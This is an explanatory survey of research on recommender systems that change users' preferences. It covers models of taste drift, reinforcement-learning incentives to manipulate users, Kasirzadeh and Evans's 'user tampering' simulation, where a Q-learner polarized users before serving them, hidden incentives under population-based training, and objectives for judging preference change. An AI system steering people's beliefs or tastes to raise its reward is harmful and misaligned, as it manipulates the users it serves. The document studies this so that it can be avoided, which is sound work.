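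If a feed shows clips every time, the person's enjoyment of them falls from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, approaching 0.4. If the feed alternates clips with something else, enjoyment of the clips settles at 0.67. The base value stays at 0.8, so after a long enough break the person enjoys clips as much as they did at first. The drop in enjoyment is therefore a change in the user state rather than a preference shift.

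*Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) defines the state as a person's whole record of choices, summarized as the share that went to each item. An unknown function turns these shares into a score for every item. The platform offers a menu, and the person picks an item with probability equal to its score divided by the total score of all items on the menu.

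Suppose an item's score is 0.2 plus 0.8 times its share of past choices. If someone has picked clips 8 times out of 10 and news twice, clips score 0.84 and news scores 0.36, and the person picks the clip from a menu of one clip and one news item 70% of the time. Because the shares are averages over all past choices, early choices become hard to undo. After 100 clips in a row, it takes 100 news items in a row to bring the share of clips down to half, and after 1,000 clips it takes 1,000.

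Agarwal and Brown find that no algorithm can be guaranteed to nearly match the best fixed way of choosing menus, even if it is given an exact description of how the person's preferences respond to their history. The best menus may require an early commitment that can't be reversed, and the platform may learn too late which commitment was right. Agarwal and Brown therefore compare the platform only with patterns of choice that it could bring about from any history.

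Against that weaker standard, the algorithm's total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round shrinks slowly, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. The guarantee also requires varied choices, a minimum score for every item, and preferences that the platform can work out for any viewing history from behaviour near one balanced history. That last condition is demanding, because the platform must be able to infer how people would choose after seeing mostly one kind of item from how they choose after seeing a mix.

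Agarwal and Brown see their result as a reason to diversify recommendations even if diversity isn't good in itself, because a platform that lets a user's history become narrow would struggle to shift that user's tastes back.

### Leaving tastes where they were

Under biased assimilation, a system can easily get high ratings by changing people's tastes, so Dean and Morgenstern propose rewarding it instead for keeping each person's current taste close to their original one.

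Always recommending the available item closest to a person's taste fails because, unless the two match exactly, the taste drifts to the item and stays there. A random mixture of items can do better, because items on different sides of the person's taste pull it in different directions. If the system knows the original taste, the items are suitable and the person becomes less impressionable over time, the total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations.

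Keeping a person's taste in place lowers the quality of recommendations. Suppose one item is 20 degrees to one side of the person's taste, for a rating of 0.94, and another is 40 degrees to the other side, for a rating of 0.77. To balance their pulls, the system has to show the closer item about 61% of the time, and the average rating stays at 0.87. If the system showed only the closer item, the rating would start at 0.94 and approach 1 as the person's taste moved 20 degrees towards that item.

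Keeping the taste stationary therefore reduces enjoyment by 0.13 per recommendation in the long run. About half of that, 0.07, is a loss as measured by the person's original taste, which the closer item suits better. The other 0.06 is enjoyment that exists only because the feed changed the person's taste.

Mixing two items at equal angles on either side of the person's taste works only when each is within 45 degrees of it. At wider angles, any small deviation to one side grows. The system also has to know the person's original taste, but asking for ratings means showing items, which changes that taste. Dean and Morgenstern prove that noiseless ratings of sufficiently varied items contain enough information to recover the original taste, at least locally, but they leave an algorithm for noisy ratings to future work.

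A user's tastes can keep shifting even when their feed is varied. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that showed only items in the direction the user's taste had just moved. For users who respond to mere exposure, it achieved higher ratings and more diverse consumption than a standard method by continually shifting their tastes. A platform that tracked only engagement and diversity would have counted this as an improvement.

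### Users who try to retrain the algorithm

All these models treat people as passive, but users can try to teach the system what they want. This is difficult for someone whose impulses conflict with their considered judgement. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses this situation. In its model, a rational "system 2" decides whether to engage with an item, an impulsive "system 1" decides for how long, and the algorithm maximizes total engagement.

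Suppose a user gets a benefit of 10 from a news session and 8 from a clip session, but the news session lasts 10 minutes and the clip session 30. If she always engages, the algorithm will show her clips. To make news the better choice for the algorithm, she has to accept clips less than a third of the time, and she loses a benefit of 8 each time she refuses.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how far ahead she looks. Suppose other users' behaviour makes clips the default, and that refusing clips once is enough to reveal her type. If γ is the weight she gives to the next session relative to the present one, accepting clips forever is worth 8/(1 − γ), while refusing once and getting news from then on is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ is above 0.8. In general, her effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), has to exceed

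benefit of news / (benefit of news − benefit of clips)

In this example that is 5 sessions, but it would be 20 if clips were worth 9.5 to her. Users who value the temptation almost as much as the alternative therefore need the most patience, though they also have the least to gain. A user who isn't patient enough accepts the clips, which serves the algorithm's objective.

A button that signals disinterest makes this easier, even though pressing it slightly lowers the user's payoff, because she can reveal what she wants without refusing so many clips. If pressing it lowers her payoff by 1, the required horizon falls from 5 sessions to about 4.2. The reduction is larger when clips hold her attention only slightly longer than news does.

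In this model, the user's tastes stay the same throughout a session, but her clicks change with her strategy. A researcher who fitted one of the earlier update rules to her clicks could mistake the refusals for a growing dislike of clips. The paper cites experiments by Haupt and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues as evidence that real users behave strategically. But its analysis makes two strong assumptions, that users know exactly what benefits them and that the algorithm knows their strategies.

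### How well supported are the rules?

The main weakness of this literature is that researchers have rarely fitted the rules to data from people. Jiang and colleagues used synthetic data. Curmei and colleagues proposed a four-step method that ends with testing a model's predictions against data, but they did not carry out that step and don't claim that their formulas will fit real recommender data well. Dean and colleagues found that researchers build most such models of content recommendation to anticipate or control harm, and few to measure what is happening on a real platform.

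Mathematical convenience has shaped the choice of rules for how preferences change. Dean and Morgenstern's proof that a random mixture works relies on a theorem about Oja's method, a statistical algorithm for finding the main direction of variation in a stream of data. The theorem applies because their update rule has the same form as the algorithm's steps. The proof is sound, but it isn't evidence that people's preferences change in this way.

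The speed at which tastes move is as uncertain as the direction. In the product experiment, drawing attention to a product's unfamiliarity cut the effect of each exposure to about a seventh. If γ fell in the same proportion, from 0.1 to 0.015, a person's taste would take 46 exposures instead of 7 to move halfway toward an item.

The choice of update rule also determines whether a shift in taste lasts. Under biased assimilation and mere exposure, only the feed moves a person's taste, so someone who quits the platform keeps the new taste forever, whereas under hedonic adaptation the shift disappears completely. A simulation can't show which is right, because the answer is built into its update rule.

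Most of these models also describe a single viewer and leave out the viewer's friends and the creators who respond to the algorithm. Researchers can use data to learn how a person's tastes change, as Carroll and colleagues do, instead of assuming a formula. But the data still have to include the situations in which people would react differently.

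## Why would a reinforcement learner change its users?

Under most of these rules, what a feed shows someone today affects what they will click on tomorrow. A system that counts only the next click ignores that effect. Reinforcement learning counts later clicks as well, so if shifting a person's taste brings more clicks in the long run, training can produce a policy that shifts it. This can happen even if no engineer intends it and the system has no concept of a preference.

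*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes the usual way to model recommendation as a Markov decision process. The state is a record of recent recommendations and the user's responses to them. An action is an item or a bundle of items to recommend, and the reward is a measure of engagement, such as clicks or likes. A discount factor between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of a reward for each step it lies in the future.

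A user's clicks don't fully reveal their interests. In an example from Kasirzadeh and Evans, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for them, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add the user's interests as a hidden variable, which makes those interests part of the environment that the system acts on. A change in the user's interests affects the algorithm's choices only through its effect on later rewards.

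### Why 14 items are different from 13

In the invented feed, each item moves the user's taste for clips, x, a tenth of the way towards 0.9 (clips) or 0.2 (news). Suppose the system knows this rule and the 50% click rate on news. Write V(n, x) for the most clicks it can expect from the next n items:

V(n, x) = the larger of 0.5 + V(n − 1, x after news) and x + V(n − 1, x after a clip)

This is a Bellman equation, the basic tool for solving decision processes. With no items left, V is 0. With one item left and x at 0.2, news is better because 0.5 is more than 0.2. Working backwards from there gives the best plan for any number of items.

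The two simplest plans are to show only news or only clips. After k clips in a row, the user's taste for clips, x, is 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.9^k, so N clips get 0.9N − 7 × (1 − 0.9^N) clicks on average, while N news items get 0.5N. Over 13 items, news gets 6.50 clicks and clips get 6.48. Over 14 items, news gets 7.00 and clips get 7.20. The best plan switches from showing only news to showing only clips when the number of items goes from 13 to 14, and those 14 clips raise the user's taste for clips from 0.2 to 0.74.

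| Plan for 14 items | Expected clicks | Taste for clips at the end |
|---|---|---|
| All clips | 7.20 | 0.74 |
| All news | 7.00 | 0.20 |
| 7 clips, then 7 news items | 6.15 | 0.37 |
| 7 news items, then 7 clips | 6.15 | 0.57 |
| Clip and news alternately | 5.88 | 0.46 |

Mixed plans do worse because clips make each other more valuable. On its own, a clip shown to this user gets 0.3 fewer clicks on average than a news item. But each earlier clip raises the chance of a click on each later one, by 0.07 if they are adjacent and by 10% less for every item between them. Any given number of clips therefore gets the most clicks when shown in one unbroken run. Each extra clip in the run also adds more to the total than the one before, so the total first falls and then rises as the run gets longer. The total is therefore always highest with either no clips or all clips.

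A myopic system compares 0.5 with 0.2 and shows news. The comparison is the same at every later step, so the system never shows this user a clip. It can still change another user's taste. If that user started with x at 0.55, the system would show only clips and drive x towards 0.9. Carroll and colleagues likewise found in a 2022 simulation that a myopic recommender pushed preferences in the same direction as a reinforcement learner, but less far. The reinforcement learner scored 35% worse on their measure of unwanted shifts.

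Real feeds have no fixed last item, so designers usually discount future rewards instead. In this feed, showing clips earns more total reward if the discount factor is above about 0.88. We can also read the discount factor as the chance that the user stays for another item. If users have more than about a 12% chance of leaving after each item, changing their taste does not increase the system's expected reward.

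The system doesn't need to know the update rule either. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the total future reward of each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step. But it has to try long runs of clips, even though the first six clips each earn less than news would. With 14 items the advantage is also hard to detect, because the difference in average clicks would reach twice its standard error only with about 650 users on each plan. With 30 items, clips earn 20.3 clicks against 15 for news, and a handful of users would be enough.

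### The general result

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, proved a general version of this. They use a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, in which the person's own reward function can change. Their theorem covers a simple case:

- The person starts with one reward function and can acquire only one other.
- The system can bring about the change by taking a particular action in a situation it can reach.
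- Nothing happens by chance, and the change is permanent.

At each step, the system is rewarded according to what the person values at that moment, which is roughly what clicks measure. Suppose its long-run average reward per step can be higher after the person changes than the best it could get if they never changed. Then, over a long enough horizon, every optimal policy changes the person. As in the feed, the system gives up a limited amount of reward to change someone, while the gain grows with every further step.

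When every optimal policy changes a person's preferences relative to a baseline, the objective creates an influence incentive. If the baseline is the news-only feed, the objective creates no influence incentive for a sequence of 13 items but does for 14. This example doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, because taste changes gradually and can change back, but the same reasoning applies.

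The theorem doesn't establish how long the horizon has to be, and it doesn't imply that the change is bad. It would apply equally to a tutoring system whose pupils come to enjoy mathematics and then work harder at it.

### Clickbait and the case for a longer horizon

Researchers have disagreed about whether keeping the planning horizon short removes a system's incentive to influence its users. Some have recommended short horizons, while others have found cases where a system that plans only one step ahead still has this incentive, or where a longer horizon removes it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

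A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because a system trained over ten steps can't learn a plan that takes twenty. It also gives influence that lowers reward at first more time to make up the loss. But a longer horizon can also include long-term downsides that a short one leaves out, and in those cases a myopic system does worse.

Their example is clickbait. Suppose a feed can show clickbait, which users click on 60% of the time at first, or news, which they click on 50% of the time. Each clickbait item disappoints users and lowers the chance of a click on every later item by 2 percentage points. A myopic system always shows clickbait because clickbait always has the better chance of an immediate click. After 20 items it has received 8.2 clicks on average, where news alone would have received 10, and its users now click on news only 10% of the time.

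A system that plans over all 20 items shows clickbait only in the last five, when few future clicks are at risk, and earns 10.3 clicks. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Similarly, *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) turns to long-horizon learning because the rule from its short-horizon analysis, though easy to interpret, missed the long-run effects on workers' health, productivity and trust in the system.

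A longer horizon only prevents harms that eventually reduce the reward. For example, a far-sighted system avoids losing users' trust because users who distrust it click less. But if users come to love sensational clips, they click more, so even a system with a very long horizon would have no reason to avoid this change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon cannot reliably remove every incentive to influence users.

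### Systems that are myopic only on paper

Making a system myopic is also harder than it looks. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed that a learner built to maximize only immediate reward can still end up giving up some of it for more reward later. They call an incentive hidden if the learner doesn't act on it, and they looked for changes to the training method that would make the learner start to do so.

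One test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point now and costs a full point in the next round. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. A myopic agent should defect, and agents trained in the ordinary way did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still optimized only its current reward. But learners that happened to cooperate built up better scores and were copied, so large populations often ended up cooperating.

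Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without such selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly experienced cooperation after cooperation and defection after defection, which made defecting look worse than it was.

Their proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits another. This reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level in most settings, but cooperation still reached 20% with small populations and very frequent selection.

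They also built a toy news recommender, in which seeing a topic always raises a user's interest in it, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, its users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Recommenders trained this way caused more shift than ordinarily trained ones only when they were more than 60% accurate, and caused less shift when they were less accurate. Context swapping did not work well here.

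A company that trains only myopic models may still select for effects that none of them was trained to produce if it compares the models in tests that last weeks and keeps the winner. Gilbert and colleagues make a related point when they describe companies' decisions about which algorithms to deploy as "human-driven RL" (reinforcement learning).

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term user tampering for a recommender that manipulates people's opinions to get more engagement later. They say the opportunity for tampering exists if a recommendation can raise later rewards by changing the user's interests. A system exploits that opportunity if its learned policy differs, in at least one situation, from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests. By this definition, a feed that learned to show 14 clips would be tampering, because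 it would have learned to show news if taste had stayed at 0.2.

They tested this with five simulated users and a simulated feed of 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing a post from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

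Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning system on these users. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session inferring their leanings. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on but which polarized them. In the second half it mostly showed them left-wing posts, which they did click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed the centrist user what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with users who were not included in training.

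The system seems to have gained very little by manipulating its users. A crude alternative, which recommended ten posts at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training runs produced the manipulative policy even though a safer one would have earned almost as much. It also means that a designer could have avoided the manipulation with little loss of reward. The comparison is imperfect, however, since ten random posts will polarize some users by accident.

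More recent work uses control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system such as an aircraft on course. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) models a recommender with an unlimited planning horizon. The recommender is rewarded for matching users' opinions and penalized for polarizing them or moving them far from where they would have been without it. With suitable weights on these terms, opinions settle. If engagement is weighted too heavily, the feedback loop between recommender and users can become unstable and defeat the purposes it was designed for.

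A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward from engagement and the penalty both grow with the square of how extreme an opinion is. If engagement has the larger weight, making an opinion more extreme always increases the system's net reward, without limit. A follow-up by Mariano and Frasca, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), avoids this by requiring a cost function with a single lowest point. The system is then stable, but the recommender still calculates the best resting point for users' opinions and steers them towards it.

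### What deployed recommenders do

Most public information about industry practice suggests that short horizons are still the norm. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), companies commonly predict the chance that a user will briefly engage with each item and show the one with the highest chance. In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues wrote that the big social media sites largely relied on static machine learning, although Google was moving towards reinforcement learning.

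The best-known case is YouTube, which tested a recommender trained with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a choice more likely if high rewards followed it. The training data came from an older system that chose videos differently, so the method reweights the data to correct for the difference. The new recommender still can't learn about videos that the older system never showed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the effects on watch time at less than 1%, in tests that changed only one component of YouTube's recommender.

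*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learns to bring users back to the Chinese video app Kuaishou. Kuaishou fully launched the system and reported consistent gains in retention and in the number of daily users.

Spotify has used reinforcement learning ideas to recommend podcasts to hundreds of millions of listeners. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) report that this approach substantially improved results over periods of months in randomized tests. *Impatient Bandits* quotes their hypothesis that good recommendations work by fostering "item-level listening habits". The designers hope for a lasting change in what people do, but this may not be a change in preferences, since a listener may have found a podcast they would have liked all along.

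Spotify's method improves part of an existing recommender once, rather than searching from scratch for the best long-run policy, and the two approaches can give very different results. In the invented feed, a single improvement to a news-only policy would never introduce clips, because one clip followed by news loses 0.3 clicks and brings no later gain. If the existing policy chose between clips and news by coin toss, half of the later items would be clips. Over a long horizon, one extra clip would then gain 0.35 later clicks, more than the 0.3 it loses at first, so the improved policy would favour clips.

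Companies have practical reasons not to use the longest horizon they can. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that return visits are rare and delayed, and that any one recommendation is only partly responsible for them. Maystre and colleagues estimate from offline experiments that modelling tailored to podcasts needs up to 120,000 times less data than a general-purpose approach.

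Much recent work therefore optimizes only up to the end of a session. In 100,000 simulated sessions, users watched 9.1% more videos for at least ten seconds and hid 2.5% fewer videos with the reinforcement learner in *RecoMind* (2025) than with a one-step system. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also reports better results than standard training, based on estimates from logged data.

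None of these gains shows that a system changed anyone's preferences, because clicks, hours and return visits can rise whether the system learns what people like or changes what they like. A system can also produce such gains without optimizing over a long horizon. *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Meta said people were spending more time on Instagram because its systems had become better at predicting what they would watch next.

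### Did the simulations assume their conclusion?

The main objection to the simulations is that their programmers built the users to be manipulable. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the shift in their news recommender happens "by construction". Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarization rule on evidence that seeing opposing views can entrench people's own, and call the rule greatly simplified. In the later YouTube experiments, described above, more balanced recommendations had no detectable effect on attitudes. If real users respond like that, the strategy that the Q-learning system found would just lose clicks.

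One reply is that these simulations test the algorithm, not the users, by showing whether ordinary training will find and use an opportunity to change people if one exists. In these cases it did, and in Krueger and colleagues' tests it sometimes did so even when the designers had tried to prevent it.

Another reply is that the incentive doesn't depend on the details of the update rule. In the feed, a slower change in taste would delay the incentive but not remove it. If each clip moved taste by 1% of the remaining distance instead of 10%, showing only clips would become the better policy at 126 items instead of 14, and someone watching 20-second videos would get through 126 of them in 42 minutes. How far tastes can move matters more. If clips could raise the click rate only to 0.6, the switch would come at 40 items, and if they could raise it only to 0.5, it would never come.

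After this reply, the disagreement is about whether a feed can bring people into a state in which they engage more, and keep them there. Carroll and colleagues gave reasons in 2022 to think it can. Some tastes are easier to serve because more content exists for them, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones. But people get bored, and they may return to their old tastes.

Researchers have also tried to make simulated users more realistic. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) drops the assumption that people click on whatever they are shown. A user who always clicks drifts away from their original opinion. One who clicks less and less avoids the drift but eventually stops using the platform. A user who adjusts their clicking to keep the drift below a chosen limit can do better than either, but only if they care enough about the drift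 and can notice it.

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use*, simulate users with a neuroscience model in which people differ in impulsiveness. In their simulations, adding a second module to the recommender to discourage very long sessions reduced addiction-like use without lowering engagement. Other researchers simulate users with language models. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) calls it an open question how well such simulations reflect human behaviour, and its own simulated users don't remember earlier posts.

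More detailed simulated users still behave as the modeler assumed they would. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) note that simulations of long-run effects start from assumptions about how recommendations influence people.

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have in practice. The feed experiments described earlier have since measured some effects, but none compared a long-horizon system with a myopic one. A platform could make that comparison by randomly assigning users to one or the other for several months, then returning everyone to the same feed.

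## Whose preferences should count when the system can change them?

If a platform ran this comparison and found that its long-horizon system had shifted users' preferences, it would have to decide whether the shift was bad. The same users might judge the shift differently before and after it happened. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but obeying would break the agreement she made with the assistant.

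Suppose also that its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging good habits. Alice may end up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

### Several judges of the same action

Carroll and colleagues designed the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), the model behind their theorem about long horizons, for such cases. It adds a set of possible selves of the person to the states and actions of an ordinary Markov decision process. Each self, written θ (here a self, not a model), includes everything about the user's state that affects ratings, not only preferences. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state and next self, given the current state, self and action. Each self has its own reward function and can rate every step, including those taken while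 the person is a different self.

A policy is optimal for a self if it earns the highest total when that self rates all the steps. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every self the person could become.

The main example is a user named Bob. At each step, the system can either show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self.

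| | System shows conspiracy content | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob's rating | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob's rating | 100 | −100 |

Ordinary Bob would want the system never to show him the content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob would want it always to show the content, even if he stopped being one. The problem is normatively ambiguous because the best policy depends on which Bob's preferences count.

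Suppose the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. Converting him loses 100 points once and gains 100 at every later step. Over two steps, converting him totals 0 points and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the best policy is to convert him.

If ordinary Bob really hates the idea, he could rate the first exposure lower than −100. To protect himself over n steps, he would have to rate it below −(90n − 100), which is −8,900 for 100 steps. But converted Bob would be equally entitled to adjust his ratings to get his way, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest never ends. The example also does not establish that 100 points mean the same to both of them.

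### Why a larger state does not settle it

It is always possible to make the self part of the state and use one reward function that depends on it, but someone must first choose how to score a person's whole history. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for any such score, an ordinary decision process exists with the same optimal policies. Its state records everything that has happened so far, and its reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the score.

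The obvious choice, letting whichever self exists at each step rate that step, already favors one answer to the question of whose preferences should count. It leaves out what ordinary Bob thinks about a future in which he is a happy conspiracy theorist, which may be what he feels most strongly about.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the same difficulty with rewards that depend on context, such as the user's latest instruction. A system that adds up these rewards across contexts gets a higher total by moving into contexts with higher rewards and staying there. It might, for instance, persuade the user to give instructions that are easier to satisfy.

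We can't determine the right answer from the structure of the problem either. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which would energize her, or leave her alone. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, while energized Diana rates them at 100 and −100. These are the same numbers as Bob's. Many people who would object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana, but any rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike.

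A critic can answer that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false or whether Diana had planned to exercise. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant for a system that works in many settings. The example therefore shows that ratings are not enough, but doesn't show that more information wouldn't help.

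Bob's case has a real counterpart in which the AI's influence went in the opposite direction. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in deeply held conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. To judge whether that influence was acceptable, most people would ask whether the AI's claims were true and whether it argued honestly, but Bob's table includes neither consideration.

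### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. In the table below, r(θ, t) is the rating that self θ gives to step t, and Σ sums over all n steps. The person's self is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θₙ at the end. When chance affects what happens, the objectives use averages over the possible histories.

The last column concerns a second character, Derek, whom Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would be unhappy and dislike the life.

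| Objective | What the system maximizes | Best policy for Bob, ordinary at first, over three or more steps | Best policy for Derek over several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t) | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | Σ r(θₙ, t) | Convert him | Make him a poet, then stop at the last step |
| Initial | Σ r(θ₀, t) | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Natural-shift | Σ r(θ, t), with each θ weighted by its probability at step t if the system did nothing | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
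| Constrained real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies under which the selves develop as they would if the system did nothing | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | r(θₜ, t) for the current step only | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Privileged | Σ r(φ, t) for one chosen self φ | Depends on φ | Depends on φ |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | Σ r(θ, t) at least as high as under inaction for every θ, with no gain left for one self that costs no other self anything | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

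**Real-time reward** assumes that each moment should be judged by the person as they are at that moment. It can justify converting Bob, and it can also favor influence that all of a person's selves oppose. Suppose the initial self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the self that influence produces rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather the system never influenced them. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

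Someone who thinks these numbers measure happiness could accept this result, since the person ends up happier. Carroll and colleagues would instead respect the wish that all of the person's selves share. The disagreement is about whether ratings by different selves are on the same scale.

**Final reward** judges everything by the user's preferences at the end, on the grounds that people understand their experiences better afterwards. But the system can influence what those preferences will be. The best policy under this objective converts Bob even if there is only one step, because he does the rating after his conversion. For Derek, the best policy makes him a poet and lets him stop just before the end, so that he is ambitious again when he judges the outcome.

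Under **initial reward**, later changes in Bob's preferences don't count, so the system seems to have no reason to cause them. This protects Bob if he starts out as his ordinary self. But if he starts out converted, the best policy keeps him that way, and would convert him again if he recovered by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him converted, he will ask for more of the same.

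People change even without the system, so **natural-shift reward** judges each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without it. It doesn't aim to help anyone become better than they would have been. It also doesn't prevent influence, because Derek would have stayed ambitious without the system, and his ambitious self approves of making him a poet.

**Constrained real-time reward** prevents influence by excluding every policy that alters how the selves develop. In most of the paper's examples, this leaves only inaction. The constraint would also exclude the tutoring system whose pupils come to enjoy mathematics.

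**Myopic reward** counts one step at a time, so the system gets no credit for a preference change that raises reward only later. But as the clickbait example showed, a change can raise reward immediately. And if Bob is already converted, the highest-reward choice at each step is still to give him more conspiracy content. Some nominally myopic systems also take later effects into account, such as a recommender that picks each video by its predicted effect on the whole session's watch time. Under idealized conditions, repeated retraining leads it to the same policy as reinforcement learning over the session.

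**Privileged reward** always uses the preferences of one self, perhaps a better-informed version of the person. An ambitious proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The objective works well if the designer picks the right self, but it was supposed to determine which self that is. The ideal self may also be impossible to become or consult. Even a good choice doesn't rule out influence, since privileging ambitious Derek still turns him into someone else.

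**Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability**, or ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy qualifies only if every self the person could become rates it at least as high as inaction. The system then picks a qualifying policy to which no self could prefer another qualifying policy without some other self rating that alternative lower. This never requires comparing one self's ratings with another's.

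In one example of a success, Taylor is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. As a cook, Taylor would prefer being a cook, and as a teacher, Taylor would prefer being a teacher, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

ParetoUD's weakness is that every self has a veto. Only inaction qualifies for Bob and Diana, whose tired self vetoes the nudge. Kanwal and Tran argue in a 2026 reply that the rule would probably recommend inaction in most real situations and so makes alignment trivial. Taylor's case is an exception, but each additional self that a person might become can add a veto and can't remove one, and real people could become many different selves. A committed conspiracy theorist who didn't want to hear counterarguments could veto a conversation like those in the 2024 experiment.

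### The poet who got what he wanted

Derek's case matters most for the initial objective, which sounds like the safest choice because it honours what people first asked for. Ambitious Derek rates the life of a poet highly, but the system can only give it to him by turning him into a person who dislikes it. The best policy under this objective therefore keeps encouraging him to write, even though the poet he has become rates each step at −10. By the poet's ratings, the total is −1,000 after 100 steps and has no lower limit.

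In a second example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. A system that serves his original wish has to make him anxious enough about dehydration to want three. He then drinks two, which his original self rates at 0, up from −1 when he drank one. His new self rates drinking two at −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target.

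In both cases the system changes the person's preferences in order to satisfy the original ones. Ignoring later preferences doesn't remove this incentive, though it does remove any incentive to change preferences as an end in itself.

Making Derek a poet would be less clearly wrong. Many people admire those who give up happiness to follow a vocation. Carroll and colleagues mark the outcome as undesirable, but say that this is their own value judgement and that readers may disagree.

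### An assistant that follows your past self

An assistant can also hold people back while constantly updating its picture of them. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, a user's values are a point in space. They move towards whatever values suit current conditions, and also towards the assistant's picture of the user. That picture follows the user with a delay:

new values = values + w × (suitable values − values) + α × (picture − values)

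new picture = picture + λ × (values − picture)

The full model adds random exploration and the influence of friends. Without these, suppose conditions shift by one unit per step in the same direction. Once the user's values and the assistant's picture of them both move at that speed, the picture lags the values by 1/λ, and the values lag the conditions by (1/w) × (1 + α/λ).

With w at 0.1 and no assistant, the user is 10 units behind. An assistant with λ at 0.05 and α at 0.1 increases that to 30 units, and one with the same λ and α at 0.5 increases it to 110. In both cases, the assistant's picture is 20 units behind the user. People in the model trust an assistant according to how well it matches their values, so they have no more reason to distrust the stronger assistant than the weaker one. Tomašev and colleagues call this kind of situation a trust trap.

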